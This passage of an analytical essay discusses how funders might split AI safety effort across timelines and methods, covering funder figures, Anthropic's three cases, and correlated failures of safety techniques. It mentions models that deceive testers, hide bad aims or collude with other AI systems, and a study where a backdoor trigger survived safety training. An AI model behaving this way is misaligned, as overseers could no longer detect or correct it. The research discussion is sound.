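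| Split (short, middle, long) | Cost if the early forecaster is right | Cost if the late forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster's best: 56%, 25%, 19% | 0 | 0.24 (18%) |
| Late forecaster's best: 25%, 42%, 33% | 0.35 (20%) | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 0.18 (11%) | 0.03 (2%) |
| Halfway between the two best: 41%, 33%, 26% | 0.08 (5%) | 0.06 (5%) |
| Nearly everything on short: 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.62 (32%) | 1.43 (70%) |

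The forecasters' estimates for the short scenario differ by a factor of three, but following the wrong forecaster wastes only about a fifth of the budget. The funder avoids most of that loss by splitting the difference. Betting nearly everything on the short scenario is wasteful even if the early forecaster is right, because the last pounds spent there achieve very little.

Diversifying limits the harm from a wrong forecast, but the choice of split still depends on a forecast. The halfway split makes sense only to someone who finds both forecasters credible. Even an equal three-way split is best only for a funder who gives the short scenario a probability of about 14% and the other two 43% each, if the stated leverage is right. Any other split would also be best for some set of probabilities, so funders who refuse to forecast still act as if they had made one.

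Leverage matters almost as much as the dates. If the early forecaster decided that the short scenario had no special leverage, its share of effort would fall from 56% to 30%, almost as far as if the forecaster adopted the late probabilities. Arguments about leverage therefore deserve as much scrutiny as forecasts, but they receive less. Estimates of leverage can't be checked against outcomes the way forecasts of dates can, because nobody can observe what the same effort would have achieved in a different decade.

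The logarithmic curve also exaggerates the harm of neglecting a scenario. In the model, giving it nothing is infinitely bad, but in reality general research and other people's money would still provide some protection.

### One person and a whole field

The split in the example is for a whole field, and individuals should not copy it. A researcher who spent 56% of the week on emergency plans, 25% on a medium-term project and 19% on teaching would probably do all three badly. Returns diminish mainly because many people are already working on the same thing, and one person's time barely changes the total. Someone joining the field should look for the work where an extra person adds most, given their skills and what others are doing.

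Suppose the field currently puts 80% of its effort into the short scenario and 10% into each of the others. The value of an extra unit of work is proportional to p × L / x.

| Scenario | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 |
| Long | 3 | 4 |

Both forecasters should tell a newcomer to work on the middle scenario, even though the early forecaster thinks the short one deserves more than half of all effort. A newcomer who accepts the early forecast should choose the short scenario only if they would be more than about 3.6 times as productive there. If the field's effort were split 40%, 35% and 25%, the early forecaster would recommend the short scenario and the late forecaster the long one. When the field's effort is badly unbalanced, a newcomer can choose well without settling which forecast is right, but the choice comes to depend on the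 forecast as effort approaches balance.

Two people with the same forecast can also reasonably make different choices. A safety researcher at a leading AI company can have an effect next year, while a school pupil cannot, so it makes sense for the pupil to study even if both of them expect AI within five years.

If members of a field disagree and each works on the scenario they find most likely, the division of effort will match the division of opinion, which may not be the best split. Opinions can also change together. Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about extinction as a small world, and METR's report alarmed many of their best-known members within weeks. If they all turned to emergency work at once, the field could lose most of its long-term projects because of a single report whose main evidence outsiders have not seen.

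Mowshowitz faults plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027, and equally plans that have no fallback if they do. It is hard for one person to meet both standards, but a field can meet them if some of its members keep working on long timelines when the news points to short ones. Those members need funders who will not withdraw support after each new forecast. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier, so a funder who rebuilt a portfolio after every update would have paid to reorganise it first for longer timelines and then for shorter ones.

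Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on short timelines, not just hedging against them. A reader of his essay thinks the field does too little for short timelines, because much of its research on problems other than controlling AI would take too long to help. Neither could point to a count of how much effort goes into each scenario. Such a count would not require forecasting AI, and given the figures above, it could be more useful to a newcomer than a better estimate of the timeline.

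## Dividing effort between safety approaches

Funders who decide how to split their money between AI timelines must still choose which safety work to support. Two researchers who both expect very capable systems by 2030 may favor very different work, because one thinks today's training methods are nearly good enough and the other thinks they will fail once a model can fool its testers. A funder who doesn't know which of them is right can also divide money between safety approaches.

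### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early plan for dividing effort between safety approaches. The company found it hard to predict how even near-future systems would behave, so it prepared for three cases instead of one.

| Case | What it assumes | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely enough, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms and perhaps help policymakers |
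| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train models |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control systems much more capable than themselves | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and press for a halt |

Anthropic's research had two aims, to make systems safer and to measure how safe they are. Making systems safer matters most in the intermediate case, where Anthropic expected research to have the greatest effect. Measurement is the closest thing in the plan to a no-regret policy because it is useful in all three cases. It can confirm that a system is safe, find the remaining problems, or show the world that nobody has a working method.

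These cases are hard to tell apart. Anthropic warned that a model that passed even very hard tests might be trustworthy or might only appear so, so the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. Its "big, risky bet" was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn the inner workings of a neural network into steps people can read. The company thought this would be very difficult, but that other methods had almost no chance of distinguishing trustworthy models from deceptive ones. Meanwhile, it would act as if the pessimistic case might be true.

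The document gives no probabilities for the three cases and no budget for any line of research. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the spending matches the stated uncertainty, and a company could call almost any mix of projects a portfolio.

### Covering the assumptions

Six years earlier, Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, had proposed spreading research across different assumptions. One assumption is that future systems will resemble current ones, which favours experiments on existing models. Researchers who doubt this tend to prefer theory. Researchers also disagree about whether to state human values explicitly or have systems learn them from data, and about whether a system built from separate parts that can check each other would be safer than a single unified system.

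In her view, a line of research is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. She applied this reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on AI safety. Its approach was controversial, but nobody else was working from the same combination of assumptions. She also suggested that funders could discard weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery.

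This spares a funder from estimating each project's chance of success, though someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. The list can also be incomplete. Krakovna's 2017 portfolio did not mention language models, which now dominate the field. It was still useful, because one of her examples was a paper in which a system learned to do a backflip from people's choices between its attempts, and companies later adopted that approach to train chatbots.

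### Where the money goes

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, estimates how much the main philanthropic funders of AI safety will give this year. The table shows the six largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Many lines of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people |
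| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Includes limits on AI development, such as off-switches |

Adding the seven smaller funders brings the total to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund warns that many figures are guesses and that some money may appear twice. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the British government's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, but nobody has published how much each backer gave.

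AI safety funding is less diversified than it looks from the number of funders. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. If the couple changed their minds or lost their fortune, much of the field would lose its funding at once.

Spending on each method is harder to determine. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automatically checked database, quotes a finding that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. Even if this is right, it covers a small part of the money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and training people at $168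 million. The split by subject is better documented. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously supported a wider range of causes, gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. Resilience against dangers other than AI therefore got a small share.

In AI safety, people are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but rely on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $120,000 per working day. At that rate, they could spend only about an hour and a half assessing a $20,000 grant for an odd idea. This favours large grants to people grantmakers already know. If the same few advisers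 choose most projects, they will repeat their mistakes across the portfolio. Krakovna's lottery would reduce both problems.

### Why the analogy with finance is weak

Investors diversify because they dislike risk. Someone with all their savings in one company could be ruined, so it may be worth accepting a slightly lower average return to avoid that. A funder who wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe as much as possible does not have this reason to diversify, because they value a 10% chance of cutting that probability by 20 percentage points twice as much as a certain cut of one point.

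A funder who is neutral about risk in this way gains from diversification only if returns diminish. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending $100 million on either of two methods gives that method a 50% chance of working. One working method is enough, and the two succeed or fail independently. The table shows what happens if the funder gives each method $50 million instead.

| Chance that a method works on $50 million | Chance that at least one works if the funder splits the money | Chance if one method gets everything |
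|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 50% |
| 25% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 50% |

In the top row returns diminish, so splitting is better. In the middle row half the money gives half the chance of success, and splitting is slightly worse because sometimes both methods work and the second success adds nothing. In the bottom row each method needs a certain size before it achieves much, so splitting is a serious mistake. Splitting breaks even when each method has a 29% chance of success on half the money.

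The bottom row shows the main objection to spreading money thinly, which probably applies to some safety research more than others. Anthropic argued that its serious work needed the largest models, because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in them. Mathematical research needs much less. Coefficient Giving's recent grants suggest that it worries about underfunding good teams, since it made most of its grants of more than $20 million for catastrophic risks this year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has given $9 million in 1,276 grants, or about $7,000 each, mostly to bring people into the field. Small grants make more sense there, because one person's change of career does not depend on anyone else's.

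Investors also have information that safety funders lack. They can look up a share's price and see how it has moved alongside others. Safety research has no market price, and its returns are rarely visible. If no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell whether a method prevented one or the danger was never there.

The gains are also shared, so a small funder or a newcomer to the field can reasonably focus on a single neglected method. That requires knowing what everyone else is doing, but Ord wrote in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work".

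### Protections that fail together

One reason for a portfolio is to split money between methods that compete to solve the problem. Another is that developers can use several methods at once, so that one catches what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its principles. It also reports that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, applies it to misuse.

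Suppose two protections each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, both fail 10% of the time and the second protection is useless. The table shows the cases in between, where each protection still fails 10% of the time overall but some failures come from a cause that defeats both.

| Chance of the shared cause | Chance that both protections fail |
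|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

If two independent safety methods each fail 10% of the time, both fail together in 1% of cases. A shared cause with a 1% chance of defeating both nearly doubles that risk, and adding more methods vulnerable to the same cause does not remove it. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent methods with the same 10% failure rate would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If a single cause with a 1% chance could defeat all ten, they would all fail about once in a hundred cases.

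Adding an unreliable method can therefore reduce risk more than adding a reliable one. In the table, the chance of disaster is 5.3% with a second protection that fails 10% of the time, half of it from a cause shared with the first, and 4% with one that fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons.

To find out which methods share causes of failure, Dung and Mai judged seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. These were:

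- developers being unwilling to bear the method's cost;
- very high or suddenly rising capability;
- models that hide bad aims from early in training;
- AI systems colluding with one another;
- misbehaviour that spreads after training on one narrow bad task;
- tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it;
- models that behave well in training but not in new situations.

Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like. In a variant, another AI model rates the answers using written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. The table shows how many conditions Dung and Mai think would make both methods in a pair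 fail.

| Pair of methods | Conditions that could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Human ratings and AI ratings | 5 |
| Human ratings and debate | 4 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Human ratings have only five of the weaknesses on this list, but AI ratings share all five, so a company that used both would get little extra protection. Representation engineering adds much more protection, which gives some support to Anthropic's bet on interpretability, though Anthropic meant a more ambitious kind.

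These counts come from Dung and Mai's reasoning, and the conditions are not equally likely. Bad behaviour in new situations, the condition that remains in the last row, could matter more than the other six together. Dung and Mai also judge iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, less favourably in their text than in their table. But there is some experimental evidence that current methods share weaknesses. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Training on human ratings, on examples of good behaviour and on deliberately difficult inputs did not reliably remove it, even in combination.

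Of the seven methods, only Scientist AI avoids the problem of new situations. This proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is for an AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would probably be less capable than ordinary models for a long time, so companies have little reason to build it. Dung and Mai suggest funding it publicly.

### Layers that weaken one another

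The same reasoning applies to larger strategies. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: the science is too hard for AI to become extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

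The calculation accounts for shared causes of failure only if the estimates for each layer do. A system hostile enough to defeat the third layer would probably be harder to detect and disable. If that lowered the last layer's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

Success in one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who put their hopes in a ban should work on turning accidents and near misses into political action, and may prefer penalties after an accident to licences beforehand. They concede that preventing any particular accident may barely change the chance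 of a ban, and certainly spares the victims. Turning near misses into political action seems the better part of their advice, because it doesn't require letting an accident happen.

### The barbell applied to safety

Taleb's barbell strategy pairs very safe investments with a few speculative ones. Applied to AI safety, it would put most effort into dependable basics, such as testing models for known dangers, monitoring them and protecting their weights. A small share would go to long shots, such as a new kind of AI or a mathematical theory of trustworthy systems. Little would go to promising extensions of today's methods, such as debate.

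The barbell strategy appears to have no prominent advocate in AI safety, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is taking a different approach. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the debate approach. Anthropic's plan included a risky bet, but the company's main hopes were for the intermediate case, and it thought scaling up human supervision with the help of AI might be the most promising approach for systems beyond human ability.

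*Against the barbell strategy* argues that even government bonds are safe only in dollar terms, and are little help in a hurricane or if the currency collapses. The basics of AI safety are also dependable only under some conditions. Testing is useful only if developers act on the results, and current training methods may fail in the conditions that would cause a catastrophe. An investor who loses the speculative 10% still has the other 90%, but a society can lose everything even if it has done the basic safety work well.

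Another problem with the barbell is that it neglects the middle. Suppose that basic work pays off in the optimistic case, extensions of today's methods in the intermediate case, and long shots in the pessimistic case. If the rule for splitting effort between timelines also applies here, each approach's share should be proportional to the probability of its case times the leverage of work in that case. If work has five times as much leverage in the intermediate case as in the others, a funder should put as little as a tenth of the money there only if the probability of that case is about 2%. The barbell therefore makes sense only if the funder is very confident that safety will turn out to be either easy or nearly impossible.

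*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also criticizes the long shots. It argues that highly abstract research gets no quick feedback from experiments, so researchers are slow to notice ideas that can't work. It compares such research to the abandoned attempt to build image recognition from applied mathematics. It also warns that policymakers in a crisis will need tested solutions, which abstract research won't have ready. This is a good argument against giving abstract research most of the money, but it is less persuasive against giving it a small share if the assumptions behind today's experiments might be wrong.

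### Bets that can do harm

A safety grant can do far more damage than the money it cost, whereas a speculative investor can lose no more than the stake. For example, the research might make AI more capable and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Training models on human ratings was done as safety research but also made chatbots commercially valuable, and people still argue about whether it should count as safety research. Anthropic says it should, partly because later safety methods built on it. Some research also creates the harmful behavior it studies. Anthropic planned to train deceptive tendencies into small models to understand them, but ruled out doing so with models capable of serious harm.

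Suppose, with invented figures, that a long-shot safety project costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. It also has a 20% chance of speeding up dangerous development enough to raise that risk by half a point. The expected benefit and expected harm are both a tenth of a point, so the grant does not reduce risk on average, even though the funder can lose only $1 million. Funding a hundred such projects would still have no expected net benefit.

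*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes safety research as unlikely to backfire and its value as "robustly positive". By contrast, *AI Safety* (2024) argues that if AI does threaten humanity's existence, safety measures can be dangerous under certain assumptions. The first claim is plausible for research that only measures models, but much less so for training methods that make them more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) recommends that funders be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good.

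At least one funder has begun to treat this as a routine problem. This year the organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside participants for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed. Such a panel can screen out some harmful projects only if its members can predict how other people will use the projects' results.

### Estimating what the split depends on

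A funder can divide money between safety methods without knowing which will work, but needs to estimate how far the methods share causes of failure, how much each gains from extra money, and how hard the problem is. Experiments can improve the first estimate. Researchers could build many small models with known faults, as Anthropic planned to do for deception, and run two safety methods on each. If each method failed on 10% of 1,000 models, they would expect about 10 joint failures with independent methods and about 53 if half of each method's failures had a shared cause, a difference that is easy to detect. They would still have to forecast whether the result holds for much more capable models, and sudden growth in capability is one of the things that might make several methods fail at once.

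Returns to scale are harder to measure, because funders rarely give similar teams very different amounts and compare the results. Coefficient Giving's larger grants might provide some evidence in a few years, if it publishes what the extra money achieved. But a team's good results with $5 million in 2024 may not predict what it could do with $70 million in 2027, when the models and the shortage of researchers will both have changed.

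People may not learn how hard AI safety is until very late. A failed safety method is evidence that the problem is hard, but a long run of well-behaved models is only weak evidence that it is easier than pessimists think if those models could be pretending. Optimists would see such a run as a reason to put less effort into long shots, while pessimists would want better ways to inspect the models' internals before cutting back on any approach.
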